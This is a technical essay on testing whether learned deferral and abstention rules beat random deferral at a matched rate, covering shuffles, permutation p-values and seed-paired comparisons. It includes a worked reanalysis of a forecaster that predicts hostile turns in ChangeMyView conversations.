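*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the human was less accurate overall than the classifier. The classifier judged whether photographs showed smooth galaxies and passed some of them to a person. The correct answer was the majority view of 30 people, and the system deferred to one of the 30 at random. When it deferred more than about 30 per cent of the photographs, the person was less accurate than the classifier on the deferred ones. At deferral rates of 20 and 10 per cent, the person was more accurate by about 7 and 10 percentage points, but neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Deferring everything lowered accuracy, so random deferral would have lowered it on average, whatever share of the photographs was deferred.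 The rule seems to have chosen photographs better than chance, but without a clear advantage over leaving them all to the classifier.

### When only one outcome is visible

How much a team can learn about selectivity depends on which outcomes it can see. The bank could fill in the δ column because the clerk read every cheque. In daily use the clerk reads only the deferred ones, so nobody knows whether the clerk would have corrected cheque 6 or spoiled cheque 9. The problem is worse in medicine, because a patient either receives the treatment or does not, and the other outcome never happens.

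A team that replays an alarm on labelled records usually knows which alerts the base system would have raised and whether each was true, so it can calculate δ for every alert it might cancel.

Palomba and colleagues consider a system that keeps the machine's answer to every case but has a human answer only for the deferred ones, so δ is known for each deferred case. They prove that the overall rise in accuracy equals the deferral rate times the average δ among deferred cases, or E[*D*δ]. This is only one of the two terms in the selectivity formula. The other uses E[δ], which also depends on how the human would have done on the cases that the machine kept. A positive average δ among deferred cases means that the human did better than the machine on those cases, but a good enough human would also do better on randomly chosen cases.

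Their test data include human answers for every case, so the human's accuracy can also be measured on the cases the machine kept. In one data set of photographs in ten categories, the human was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than the machine over all photographs, and 26.5 points more accurate on the roughly 10 per cent that the best system deferred. Deferral therefore raised overall accuracy by about 2.7 points. Random deferral at the same rate would have raised it by about 0.2 points, so almost all of the gain came from selection. A bank could make the same calculation by having its clerk also read a random sample of the cheques that the machine kept. This takes some of the clerk's time but puts no customer at risk, since the machine's reading still goes into the account.

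Sometimes the machine's answer is available only for the cases it keeps and the human's only for those it defers. For such data, Palomba and colleagues compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the difference in accuracy is an estimate of δ at the threshold. In their simulated data, this estimate was close to zero at about the coverage where the system was most accurate, so it is a good guide to whether to defer more or less. The estimate doesn't give E[δ], so it can't be used to calculate selectivity.

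A randomised experiment can estimate selectivity even when nobody sees both outcomes for any case, because a covariance depends only on averages. The team records whether the rule would defer each case, but flips a coin to decide whether to defer it. Within each of the two groups, cases the rule would defer and cases it would keep, the difference in average outcome between those actually deferred and those actually kept estimates the group's average δ. Selectivity is the difference between the two groups' average δ, multiplied by *d*(1 − *d*), where *d* is the rule's deferral rate. Imai and Li use an estimator based on the same principle and prove that it is unbiased for a fixed rule with no budget limit, however the rule makes its choices.

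### The score without abstention

When a classifier can abstain, its own answer may be missing. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, give the example of a company that offers a free image classifier that sometimes abstains and a paid version that always answers. A customer who wants to judge the paid version sees only the answers the free one gives. Choe and colleagues define the counterfactual score as the average score a classifier would have had if it could not abstain.

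Random abstention leaves selective accuracy (one minus selective risk) unchanged on average, so the counterfactual score is also the random baseline for selective accuracy. The gain over random abstention is therefore selective accuracy minus counterfactual accuracy. Multiplying this gain by coverage gives the covariance, whatever fixed value the team assigns to an abstention.

Choe and colleagues report all three figures for two simulated classifiers, though they use them for a different purpose.

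| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 55% | 62% |
| Selective accuracy | 86% | 81% |
| Counterfactual accuracy | 86% | 74% |
| Gain over random abstention | 0 points | 7 points |

Selective accuracy alone would lead a customer to prefer A, the better classifier, even though abstaining on 45 per cent of cases did not improve A's accuracy. B was the weaker classifier, but it gained accuracy by abstaining. Both classifiers abstained near their own decision boundaries, where a classifier is usually least reliable. In this simulation, however, the 15 per cent label noise affected all regions alike, and A's boundary was nearly right, so A was no more likely to be wrong near its boundary than elsewhere.

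Choe and colleagues knew the counterfactual scores because they ran the simulation. An outside evaluator can estimate them only if the test data are independent of the training data and the classifier has at least a small chance of answering every kind of input. If it always abstains on certain inputs, its hidden answers there could be arbitrarily bad, and data from other inputs would not reveal this. Choe and colleagues suggest that auditors require vendors to build in a small chance of answering.

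Palomba and colleagues object that randomly choosing which cases to defer to a human expert is impractical or unethical. The objection is reasonable if the machine's answer decides what happens to a patient. But a vendor can log the machine's answer for the auditor and still leave the decision to the expert.

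## How to match the rate and test the difference

The selectivity formula compares a learned rule with a random draw at the same rate. To build that draw, a team has to choose which decisions to count, which data to count them on, and how to randomise.

Some baselines can't match a rule's abstention rate. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (2026) describes a gate that adopts a trading strategy only if it passes four criteria, and abstains if every candidate fails. The first two controls for this gate didn't work. One admitted strategies above a cut-off in past performance and took the best of them, which was always the strategy that a trader without a gate would have picked. The other kept a few strategies at random and took the best of those, so it never abstained. The version that worked adopts the top performer with a fixed probability, set to match the gate's adoption rate, and otherwise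 abstains. The match is still imperfect because the gate can reject the top performer and adopt a runner-up, which the control never does. Part of any gain may therefore come from switching strategies rather than from abstaining.

### Which decisions to count

As the screening example showed, the control for a rule that cancels alerts has to match the rule's share of would-be alerts, not its share of all cases. The mismatch is even larger if the rate is calculated over individual checks. Suppose an alarm checks 1,000 patients ten times each and would raise 260 alerts, at most one per patient. A rule that cancels 78 of them acts on 30 per cent of the alerts but only 0.78 per cent of the checks. A control that picks 0.78 per cent of checks at random would cancel about two alerts.

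With continuous monitoring, the team also has to decide which hours to count. Some devices that predict epileptic seizures stay silent for a while after each alarm, so *EEG epilepsy seizure prediction* divides the number of false alarms by the hours in which an alarm was possible. If a device raises 12 false alarms in 24 seizure-free hours and stays silent for an hour after each, its rate is one per available hour. Dividing by all 24 hours would give one every two hours, and a random alarm with that rate and the same silent periods would sound only about eight times.

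Seizure researchers also learned that a rate per hour says little about the result per seizure. *A Generative Model to Synthesize EEG Data for Epileptic Seizure Prediction* gives the chance that a random alarm sounds at least once in a given window as roughly

1 − e<sup>−(alarms per hour × hours in the window)</sup>

If random alarms occur on average once every five hours, the chance that at least one falls within a half-hour window is about 10 per cent, rising to 86 per cent for a ten-hour window. DiLorenzo, Leyde and Kaplan (2019), in *Neural State Monitoring in the Treatment of Epilepsy*, note that with a long enough window and frequent enough seizures, an arbitrary algorithm could appear to predict nearly every seizure. They describe Snyder and colleagues' 2008 remedy of subtracting the recall of a chance predictor that spends the same proportion of time under warning.

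### Where to measure the rate

A learned rule rarely defers at exactly the same rate on new data as on its training data. Suppose it deferred 30 per cent of alerts in training but 40 per cent in the test. If the team sets the control's rate from the training data, the learned rule cancels 104 of 260 alerts and the control cancels 78. In the screening example, the 26 extra cancellations would remove 18 false alerts on average even if the rule chose them at random. That lowers the FPR by 2 percentage points, more than the 1.3 points the learned rule gained from selection.

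Some of this drift is sampling error. A rate of 30 per cent measured on 100 validation alerts has a standard error of 4.6 points. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends larger held-out sets, conservative confidence bounds and thresholds averaged over several splits. Larger samples don't help if the test cases differ in kind from the validation cases. *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty* (2026) reports an example from molecular prediction, using a related method that outputs a set of possible answers meant to include the right one 90 per cent of the time. After calibration on molecules that shared their chemical scaffolds with the training data, the sets included the right answer only 84.1 per cent of the time on molecules that did not.

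The simplest solution is to make the control defer at the same rate as the learned rule does on the test data. The control takes only this one number from the test data and still doesn't use the content of any case, so this isn't cheating in the way that tuning the learned rule on test data would be. *Resample or Reroute?* (2026) matches its random mixture of actions to the learned policy's frequencies on held-out data, so the policy can't outperform the mixture just by choosing a cheap or common action more often. The choice of split can matter. In the conversation study by Kim and colleagues, the random baseline's FPR was between 29.3 and 32.0 per cent, depending on which split supplied its rate.

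### Coin flips, shuffles and averages

Shuffling the learned rule's own decisions matches its deferral rate exactly. If the rule defers 78 of 260 alerts, the engineer assigns its 78 "defer" and 182 "keep" decisions to the alerts in random order, so every draw defers exactly 78. Flipping a weighted coin for each alert, with a deferral probability of 0.3, also defers 78 on average, but the standard deviation is 7.4, so a single run could easily defer 68 or 88.

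The shuffle is also a more sensitive test than coin flips. Both methods cancel 54 false alerts on average, but the standard deviation is 6.1 with coin flips and 3.4 with shuffles, because coin flips also vary the number of deferrals. The learned rule in the screening example cancelled 66 false alerts, which is about 2 standard deviations above the average with coin flips and 3.5 with shuffles.

*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses both kinds of control to study models trained on a teacher model's choices between words. One control picks a side at random for each prompt, at the teacher's overall rate. The other rearranges the teacher's choices so that every word appears exactly as often as before.

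A single shuffle is rarely enough for a reliable baseline. Suppose a weaker rule cancels 57 false alerts, three more than the average for chance. Nearly a quarter of shuffles would do at least as well, so comparing the rule with only one could make it look worse than chance, or much better than it is. Averaging 100 shuffles cuts the baseline's standard deviation from 3.4 false alerts to about 0.3.

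For simple counts, the team can calculate the average directly, without random draws, and seizure researchers do the same. According to *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction*, a chance predictor's expected recall equals the proportion of time it spends under warning, and a binomial formula gives the probability that it does at least as well as the real algorithm. If a device is under warning 30 per cent of the time and predicts seven of ten seizures, a chance predictor would do at least as well about 1 per cent of the time.

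### Shuffling within groups

A rule can beat a plain shuffle by using information the team already had. Suppose the base system scores each alert, and the team divides the 260 alerts into a weaker and a stronger half.

| | Weak alerts | Strong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False | 110 | 70 |
| True | 20 | 60 |
| Deferred by the learned rule | 78 | 0 |
| False among the deferred | 66 | 0 |

The rule cancels 12 more false alerts than a shuffle over all the alerts, but this whole gain comes from deferring weak alerts, which the team could have done without training anything. Of the 130 weak alerts, 110 are false, so 78 picked at random would include 66 false ones on average, as many as the rule cancels.

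To shuffle within groups, the engineer randomly reassigns the rule's decisions separately in each group, so that each keeps its own deferral rate. The groups might be ranges of the base system's score, lengths of text, hospitals or types of patient. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* similarly groups prompts by difficulty and has the control depart from the original model's choices as often as the teacher does within each group. It also forces the control to disagree with the teacher on half of the prompts. A shuffle for testing a deferral rule should not include that constraint, because it must be able to produce any arrangement, including the rule's own.

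Steps in a sequence can also be grouped by position. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that interrupting an AI agent only after its fifth step worked about as well as the best trained critic, so a critic should also be compared with a control that interrupts at the same steps.

Very narrow groups make the comparison uninformative. If every group contains a single alert, the shuffle can only reproduce the learned rule, so the gain is always zero. A team may also want to count what the grouping captures as part of the rule's gain. If the rule had to learn that weak alerts are usually false, the gain over the plain shuffle includes the benefit of that learning, while the gain over the grouped shuffle excludes it. Reporting both gains shows how much of the selectivity the groups account for.

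### When a deferred alert can fire later

After deferring an alert, many alarm systems look again at the next step and may raise it then. Random deferral then benefits from the extra observation, so the simple arithmetic for cancelled alerts no longer holds.

In a hypothetical set of 600 cases, the base system would raise an alert at the first of two steps, falsely in 300 and correctly in the other 300. By the second step, 20 per cent of the false cases and 80 per cent of the true ones still look alarming. An alert at the second step is still in time, and a case with no alert by then counts as no alert.

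If a fair coin flip decides whether to issue or defer each would-be alert, the system issues 150 false and 150 true alerts at the first step and defers the rest. Of the deferred cases, 30 false and 120 true ones would still trigger alerts at the second step, and the system issues half of each. It ends with 165 false and 210 true alerts, so its precision rises from 50 to 56 per cent. Precision rises even though the deferrals are random, because waiting gives the base system time to correct some of its mistakes.

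The result also depends on how deferrals cluster within a case. The table includes two other rules that pick cases blindly. One never defers the same case twice, and the other always defers a case again after deferring it once.

| | First would-be alert deferred | Second would-be alert deferred | False alerts | True alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deferral | 0% | none arises | 300 | 300 | 50% |
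| Fair coin | 50% | 50% | 165 | 210 | 56% |
| Defers once at most | 67% | 0% | 140 | 260 | 65% |
| Always defers again | 40% | 100% | 180 | 180 | 50% |

All three rules defer exactly half of the would-be alerts they meet, yet they end with different numbers of alerts (375 of 750, 400 of 800 and 360 of 720), and their precision differs by up to 15 points. A learned rule that deferred each case at most once would beat the fair coin on both false and true alerts without telling any two cases apart. If it kept deferring the same cases, it would look worse than chance.

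A better control matches the deferral rate separately for the first would-be alert in a case, the second, and so on. With deferral probabilities of 67 and then 0 per cent, the random version of the second rule also produces 140 false and 260 true alerts on average, and the apparent gain disappears. The team should still compare the final alert rates and how late the alerts come, because a rule that selects well will change which cases reach the second step.

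To run this control, an engineer has to replay the base system from the start of each case. Shuffling a log of the learned rule's decisions doesn't work, because a different choice at the first step creates or removes a decision at the second. Replaying is easy with a recorded conversation. But if deferring changes what happens next, as when a user who gets no warning keeps typing, the recording doesn't show what would have followed, and the engineer needs a live experiment.

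### Could chance have done as well?

Once the control is fair, the team can calculate how often chance would match the learned rule. In the screening example, 180 of the 260 would-be alerts are false, and the rule defers 78 alerts, of which 66 are false. If it picked blindly, its choice would be like drawing 78 balls without replacement from an urn with 180 red and 80 white ones. The number of red balls follows the hypergeometric distribution, with

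mean = *n* × *K*/*N* = 54

variance = *n* × (*K*/*N*) × (1 − *K*/*N*) × (*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1) ≈ 11.7

where *N* is the number of alerts, *K* the number of false ones and *n* the number deferred. The standard deviation is about 3.4, so the rule's 66 lies 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A blind draw would do at least as well about once in 4,000 tries.

A study a tenth of the size would give much weaker evidence of selection. Suppose it has 26 alerts, 18 of them false, and the rule defers eight, of which seven are false. That is 88 per cent, slightly better than the 85 per cent in the larger study, but deferring eight alerts at random would do at least as well about 19 per cent of the time.

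The hypergeometric formula applies only to counts like these. For other measures, such as average cost or delay, the team can run a permutation test. It computes the learned rule's result, shuffles the decisions *m* times, recomputes the result each time and counts the number *b* of shuffles that do at least as well. The p-value, the probability of so good a result if the rule picked blindly, is then

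*p* = (*b* + 1) ÷ (*m* + 1)

The formula adds one to both *b* and *m* because the learned rule's own arrangement is one that chance could have produced. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that many researchers leave out these ones and divide *b* by *m*. With 20 shuffles, a test at the 5 per cent level would then give a false positive 9.5 per cent of the time. If none of 999 shuffles matches the rule, the correct p-value is 0.001, not zero. The error becomes serious when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero by luck and remain significant after any correction for the number of tests. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives proofs and conditions for the formula, and notes that adding the unshuffled arrangement to the random ones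 gives the same result.

Shuffling alerts one by one assumes that they are independent under chance. Ten alerts from one patient may all be false for the same reason, such as a loose electrode, and a rule that detects the loose electrode gets credit for ten successes. Swapping whole records of decisions between patients with the same number of alerts would avoid this. *Ambulatory seizure forecasting with a wrist-worn device* similarly preserves patterns in time when it randomises each patient's history, moving the seizures but keeping their number and the distribution of intervals between them.

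### How much the rule would gain on new cases

Both tests treat the alerts as fixed, so a small p-value is evidence that the rule chose better than chance among these 260. A hospital also wants to know how much it would gain on the next 260. If the alerts' outcomes are known, we can estimate the uncertainty in that gain with the ordinary standard error of a covariance. The rule cancelled 12 more false alerts than chance, with a standard error of about 3. It almost certainly selects better than chance, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain runs from about 6 to 18 per 260 alerts, a threefold range.

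When only one outcome per case is visible, Imai and Li estimate the PAPE, the gain over random treatment at the same rate, from a randomised trial. If the rule would treat 30 per cent of people, each person it would treat gets a weight of 0.7, and everyone else gets −0.3. Imai and Li multiply each person's outcome by the weight, average the products among the people who received the treatment, and subtract the average among those who did not. They then multiply the difference by *n*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of people, to remove a small bias from estimating the 30 per cent on the same sample.

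The variance of this estimate is approximately

*S*<sub>1</sub>²/*n*<sub>1</sub> + *S*<sub>0</sub>²/*n*<sub>0</sub> + a correction

where *S*<sub>1</sub>² and *S*<sub>0</sub>² are the variances of the weighted outcomes with and without treatment, and *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>0</sub> are the sizes of the two groups. The first two terms are the standard formula for a difference between two averages, which Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923. The correction arises because everyone's weight depends on the same estimated rate. Li and Imai explain that it usually makes the variance smaller when the rule treats about half of the people and the average effect isn't too small. The result requires random sampling, random assignment and no effect of one person's treatment on another.

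Imai and Li checked their 95 per cent intervals in simulations. With samples of only 100 people, the intervals for fixed rules contained the true value in 93 to 97 per cent of trials, but they were wide. In one simulation the true PAPE was 0.066, and the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.124 with 100 people and 0.026 with 2,000. A study of 100 people would usually have missed a gain of that size.

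A team with little data may want to train and test a rule on the same sample. Imai and Li divide the sample into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, and repeat until every part has been used for testing. Their variance formula accounts for the random split. Because each part tests a slightly different rule, the average result describes the learning method, not the particular rule the team will deploy.

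Li and Imai also compare two designs for a live trial. A team could assign half of the cases to the learned rule and half to random deferral at the same rate, or it could flip a coin for every case, as in the experiment described earlier. Under simplifying assumptions, including equal-sized groups, the second design gives the more precise estimate. It can also be used to evaluate any number of rules, while the first can be used to evaluate only one.

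### Random seeds and chosen thresholds

Training a neural network involves randomness, so researchers often repeat it with several random seeds, the numbers that start the random process. Some seeds yield a better base system than others, and this variation can hide a consistent gain from the learned rule. In the invented results below, the team runs both the learned rule and random deferral on the base system from each seed.

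| Seed | FPR, random deferral | FPR, learned rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 13.0% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 17.6% | 16.0% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 12.4% | 12.0% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 16.1% | 14.0% | 2.1 |
| Average | 14.4% | 13.0% | 1.4 |

If the team treats the two columns as separate samples, the difference of 1.4 points has a standard error of about 1.5 and looks like noise. If it takes the difference within each seed first, the standard error is about 0.3. Readers can't make the second calculation when a paper reports only an average and a standard deviation for each method.

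*Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), which studies when a language model should check its own answer, applies the same principle to individual examples. The model makes each first attempt once, and every policy acts on that same attempt. *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (2026), a study of walking robots, compares a learned selector with its matched random mixture seed by seed. The selector reduced the robot's work in seven of ten seeds, by less than 1 per cent. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in ten about 17 per cent of the time, so the number of wins alone is weak evidence. More seeds also can't replace more test cases, because five seeds tested on the same 26 alerts still reflect only 26 alerts.

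Choosing the threshold on the test set can also bias the comparison. Suppose a rule has no selectivity, and the team tries 20 thresholds on the test set and reports the best one. If the 20 results were independent, at least one would pass a test at the 5 per cent level 64 per cent of the time. Neighbouring thresholds defer many of the same alerts, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 per cent. Setting a threshold on the evaluation data only to reach a planned deferral rate is much safer. Imai and Li derive a bound on the resulting bias, and in their simulations with 100 people it was at most 0.008.

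The usual remedy is to choose the threshold on validation data and run the test once. If there are too few cases for that, the team can include the threshold search in the permutation test. They shuffle the rule's scores among the alerts, pick the best threshold for each shuffle in the same way as for the real scores, and compare the rule's best gain with the best gains from the shuffles.

### What to report

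A paper that compares a learned deferral rule with random deferral should give:

- the decisions eligible for deferral, and how many the test data contain
- the deferral rate and final alert rate of both versions on the test data, and the split that supplied the control's rate
- the way the control randomises, any groups it shuffles within, and the number of draws or the formula for the average
- the numbers of true and false alerts for the base system, the learned rule and the control
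- the gain over the control with a confidence interval, and the difference for each seed
- the data used to choose the threshold, and how many thresholds the team tried
- for an alarm that looks again, the deferral rates at the first, second and later would-be alerts in a case, and the delay before alerts

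## A worked case: warning that an online conversation will turn hostile

Kim and colleagues' conversation forecaster is meant to warn participants or a moderator that a discussion is heading for a personal attack, while there is still time to calm it down. They tested their deferral rule against both a random control and a tuned threshold, and they published enough figures for a reader to redo the comparison.

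### The task and the base model

The main data set comes from *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025). It contains 19,578 conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Half of the conversations end with a comment that moderators removed for rudeness or hostility, and these are the positive cases. Each is paired with a calm conversation of similar length under the same original post, so a model can't score well just by learning which topics make people angry. The test set is a fifth of the data, about 3,900 conversations.

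The base system is Gemma2 9B, an open-weight language model from Google that the researchers fine-tuned for this task. After every comment, it estimates the probability that the conversation will end in an attack. If the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold, the system raises an alert. A conversation with at least one alert counts as a predicted attack, even if the estimate later falls. The model never receives the final comment, which would reveal the answer. Gemma2 was the most accurate of the 13 models Tran and colleagues compared, at 71.0 per cent.

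The model's training may explain some of its false alarms. It is trained only on snapshots taken just before the final comment. If a conversation became heated and then cooled, the model sees only the cooled state, so it has few examples to learn from in telling a passing quarrel from a lasting one. Tran and colleagues suspect that models trained this way overestimate the risk at heated moments. In support, they report that the most accurate threshold was above 0.5 in 28 of 30 training runs, with an average of 0.65. Without tuning the threshold, Gemma2's accuracy drops to 67.4 per cent. A deferral rule added to this model may therefore correct a weakness that different training would have avoided.

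### Nine volunteers and 84 conversations

Kim and colleagues turned the same task into a game to find out how people handle it. Nine university students volunteered and played it on 84 conversations. After reading each comment, a player either reveals the next one or guesses that the conversation will turn hostile. Players never see the attack itself.

The players had a much lower FPR than the model. A higher threshold for raising an alert does not seem to explain the difference. If the players had been waiting for stronger signs of trouble, the model's estimate should have been unusually high when they raised alerts, but it averaged 0.61 then, compared with 0.72 when the model raised them. Kim and colleagues conclude that people let some tense moments pass because they expect the tension to subside.

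Another possible explanation is that people are better at judging how tense a moment is. Someone who can tell that a blunt question is sincere has no tension to wait out. Both averages are the model's own estimates, so they can't separate better judgement from better timing, and nine students are a small sample. The experiment is better read as the source of the idea for the deferral rule than as evidence that the rule works.

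### Ten simulated replies

The rule applies only at tense moments, when the estimate exceeds the threshold and the base system would raise an alert. A second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on ChangeMyView conversations, then writes ten possible next replies. The base model scores the conversation again with each reply added. A simulated reply counts as calm if the new estimate is no longer above the threshold. If more than seven of the ten are calm, the system defers. With *P* for the current estimate and *T* for the threshold, the system raises an alert only when

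*P* > *T* and number of calm replies ≤ 7

A deferral lasts until the next real comment, when the system runs the whole check again.

Kim and colleagues describe one thread, about age-gap relationships, in which the third comment is a pointed question about the previous speaker's beliefs. The estimate rises to 0.65, but nine of the ten simulated replies are calm, so the system defers. The real reply lowers the estimate to 0.50. The conversation ends without an attack, so the base system would have raised a false alarm.

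In another thread, about the Christian God, one user tells another that a crude remark contributes nothing. Again the estimate is 0.65, nine simulated replies are calm, and the system defers. The next real comment is milder overall but ends with a sarcastic jab, which none of the simulated replies did. The estimate falls to 0.47 and then rises only to 0.53, too low for an alert, before someone posts a comment that the moderators remove. The rule correctly predicted a calmer next comment but missed the attack because it simulates only one reply ahead.

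### The published results

The figures below are percentages, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds.

| | FPR | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 34.3 | 76.1 | 69.1 | 70.9 |
| Selective deferral | 26.7 | 68.4 | 72.1 | 70.9 |
| Random deferral | 30.2 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| Threshold tuned to the same FPR | 26.7 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 70.0 |

Selective deferral lowers the FPR by 7.6 points and leaves accuracy unchanged, but it also lowers recall by 7.7 points. Warnings come about as early as before, on average 3.8 comments ahead instead of 3.9.

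The test set has about 1,960 conversations of each kind, so the rule removes roughly 150 false alerts and 150 true ones, and accuracy barely changes. The rule makes almost no difference to a forum that considers a missed attack as bad as a false alarm. It helps a forum that considers false alarms worse and harms one that considers missed attacks worse.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the simulated replies would help without a deferral rule. They adapted the method from Zhang, McKeown and Muresan's *Forecasting Conversation Derailments Through Generation*, which predicts an outcome from the consensus of several simulated continuations. Averaging the estimates over the ten replies gave an FPR of 36.2 per cent, and a majority vote gave 36.9 per cent, both higher than the base system's. So the simulations lowered the FPR only when the system used them to hold alerts back.

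Another baseline deferred when the models from the five seeds disagreed about how tense a moment was. Its FPR was 33.2 per cent and its recall was 75.0 per cent. These figures are so close to the base system's that this baseline must have removed very few alerts, so it is a weak test of whether simulation picks better moments than disagreement does.

### How much the seeds vary

The five runs differ a good deal. The standard deviation of the FPR is 4.0 points for the base system, 3.1 for selective deferral and 3.8 for random deferral. Accuracy varies much less, by 0.8 points or under. On a balanced test set,

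accuracy = (recall + 100 − FPR) ÷ 2

so a seed that produces more alerts of both kinds moves the FPR and recall up together and barely changes accuracy.

The same formula points to a probable misprint in the appendix, which gives the recall of random deferral a standard deviation of 0.48 points. The figure for every other version is above 4. If recall had varied so little while the FPR varied by 3.8 points, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at least 1.7, but the printed value is 0.79. The intended figure for recall was presumably about 4.8.

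If we treat the five seeds for selective deferral and the five for random deferral as separate samples, the two methods' FPRs differ by 3.5 points with a standard error of about 2.2, which is weak evidence of a difference. Their accuracies differ by 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.5, which is much stronger evidence. Comparing the methods seed by seed would be a more sensitive test than either of these comparisons.

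### Three random rates and three answers

Kim and colleagues built the random control by removing the simulated replies from the decision. At each tense moment, the control defers with a fixed probability, equal to the share of tense moments in the training data at which the full rule deferred. This lowers the FPR from 34.3 to 30.2 per cent, a little over half of the full rule's 7.6-point reduction.

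That share depends heavily on which data the probability comes from. The appendix reports two more versions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Data that set the random rate | FPR | Recall | Accuracy | Alert rate | Share of the 7.6-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 30.2 | 69.0 | 69.4 | 49.6 | 54% |
| Validation | 29.3 | 67.1 | 69.0 | 48.2 | 66% |
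| Test | 32.0 | 72.3 | 70.2 | 52.2 | 30% |

Kim and colleagues describe the version with the test rate as giving a similar result. Selective deferral is more accurate than random deferral in all three versions, though with the test rate the margin is only 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.5. The attribution of the fall in FPR is less robust, because the share due to chance ranges from under a third to about two thirds, depending on the split.

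The rule should defer at almost the same rate on the validation and test splits, since both contain nearly 4,000 conversations from the same forum that the forecaster did not train on. Yet the two deferral rates lead to alert rates four points apart, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Something else must differ between the two calculations, and until that is clear, none of the three versions can be called the correct control.

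### Equal deferral, unequal alerts

The alert rates suggest a better comparison. Because half the test conversations are hostile, the alert rate is the average of the FPR and recall. It is 55.2 per cent for the base system and 47.6 per cent for selective deferral. All three random versions produce more alerts than the rule they are supposed to match.

For the version with the test rate, this is expected when a deferred alert can come back one comment later. The learned rule tends to defer when the estimate is about to fall, so fewer of its alerts come back.

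Part of the rule's lower FPR relative to any of these controls is therefore due to its lower alert rate. We can correct for this by calculating the base system's expected results after cancelling about 14 per cent of its alerts at random, which brings its alert rate down to 47.6 per cent as well. On the ROC plot, this moves the base system along a straight line towards the origin.

| | FPR | Recall | Accuracy |
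|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 34.3 | 76.1 | 70.9 |
| Base alerts cancelled at random | 29.5 | 65.6 | 68.0 |
| Selective deferral | 26.7 | 68.4 | 70.9 |

About 4.8 points of the 7.6-point fall in the FPR come from raising fewer alerts. The remaining 2.8 points or so come from the choice of which alerts to drop, which also keeps recall about 2.8 points higher than dropping the same number at random would. The two gains are equal because the classes are balanced. The rule drops about 300 alerts, half of them false. A random 300 would have included about 93 false ones, since 31 per cent of all base alerts are false.

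The middle row is calculated from published averages, not measured in an experiment. Calculating it separately for each seed would give slightly different figures and, more usefully, a standard error.

Half of the ChangeMyView conversations in the test end with a comment that moderators removed, a larger share than on the forum itself. When attacks are rare, selection improves recall more than the FPR, as in the screening example. Suppose that one conversation in twenty turns hostile, and that the FPR and recall stay as they are in the test. The rule then cancels about 72 false alerts and 4 true ones per 1,000 conversations, a much better ratio than the one for one in the test. But cancelling the same number of alerts at random would lower the FPR to 27.1 per cent, almost as low as the rule's 26.7, so selection would explain only 0.4 points of the 7.6-point fall. Recall would differ more,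 at 68.4 per cent with the rule and 60.2 per cent with random cancellation. Even with the rule, only about 12 per cent of the alerts would be right, up from 10.5 per cent without it.

### What waiting is worth

Cancelling alerts is a slightly harsh control because it leaves out the second look that random deferral allows. All three actual random runs do a little better than the straight line predicts. For the version with the training rate, cancellation at the same alert rate would give an FPR of 30.8 per cent and a recall of 68.4 per cent, whereas the actual run had 30.2 and 69.0. The other two versions do better than cancellation by 0.4 to 0.7 points on each measure.

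The likely reason is that false alerts fade more often than true ones. Tran and colleagues count a conversation as a recovery if the base system raises an alert but its estimate is back below the threshold by the last comment it receives. In their runs, false alerts made up 17.1 per cent of all test conversations and recoveries that ended calmly made up 8.4 per cent, so about half of the false alerts had faded by the end. True alerts made up 38.1 per cent and recoveries that ended in an attack made up 6.6 per cent, so about one in six of the true alerts had faded.

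A system that always waited for the last comment before deciding would therefore have an FPR of about 17.4 per cent, a recall of 62.9 and an accuracy of 72.8. That beats the deferral rule's accuracy without any simulation, which shows how much a forecaster can gain just by waiting. Nobody could deploy such a system, because a live system can't identify the last comment before an attack in advance, and a warning at that point would leave little time to act.

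This affects the estimate of how much selection contributes. If random deferral lowered the alert rate further, to 47.6 per cent, the trend between the training and validation versions suggests an FPR of about 28.9 per cent and a recall of about 66.2 per cent. The gain from selection would then be about 2.2 points on each measure, rather than 2.8. This extrapolation is rough because it uses only two runs, but a new run at the right alert rate would be easy. On either estimate, selection helps and accounts for less than half of the fall in FPR.

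### Did the rule defer at the right moments?

Kim and colleagues also offer more direct evidence of selection. The estimated risk fell at the next comment after 83.5 per cent of the rule's deferrals, but after only 55.3 per cent of the base system's alerts overall. The second figure is the chance baseline, roughly what a rule that deferred at random would achieve.

The 28-point lead can't be compared directly with the gain of two or three points in FPR, because they measure different things. The 83.5 per cent includes any fall in the estimate, even one too small to bring it below the threshold. It also includes falls that come before an attack. In the thread about the Christian God, for example, the deferral was a success by this measure but a missed attack in the final score. Only about half of the alerts that the rule dropped for good were false.

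The check is also partly circular. The base model scores the simulated replies that lead to a deferral and then scores the real reply that decides whether the deferral was right. If it consistently underrates sarcasm, it will do so in both steps. The result is good evidence that the simulations predict the model's next estimate, but weaker evidence that they predict how people will behave.

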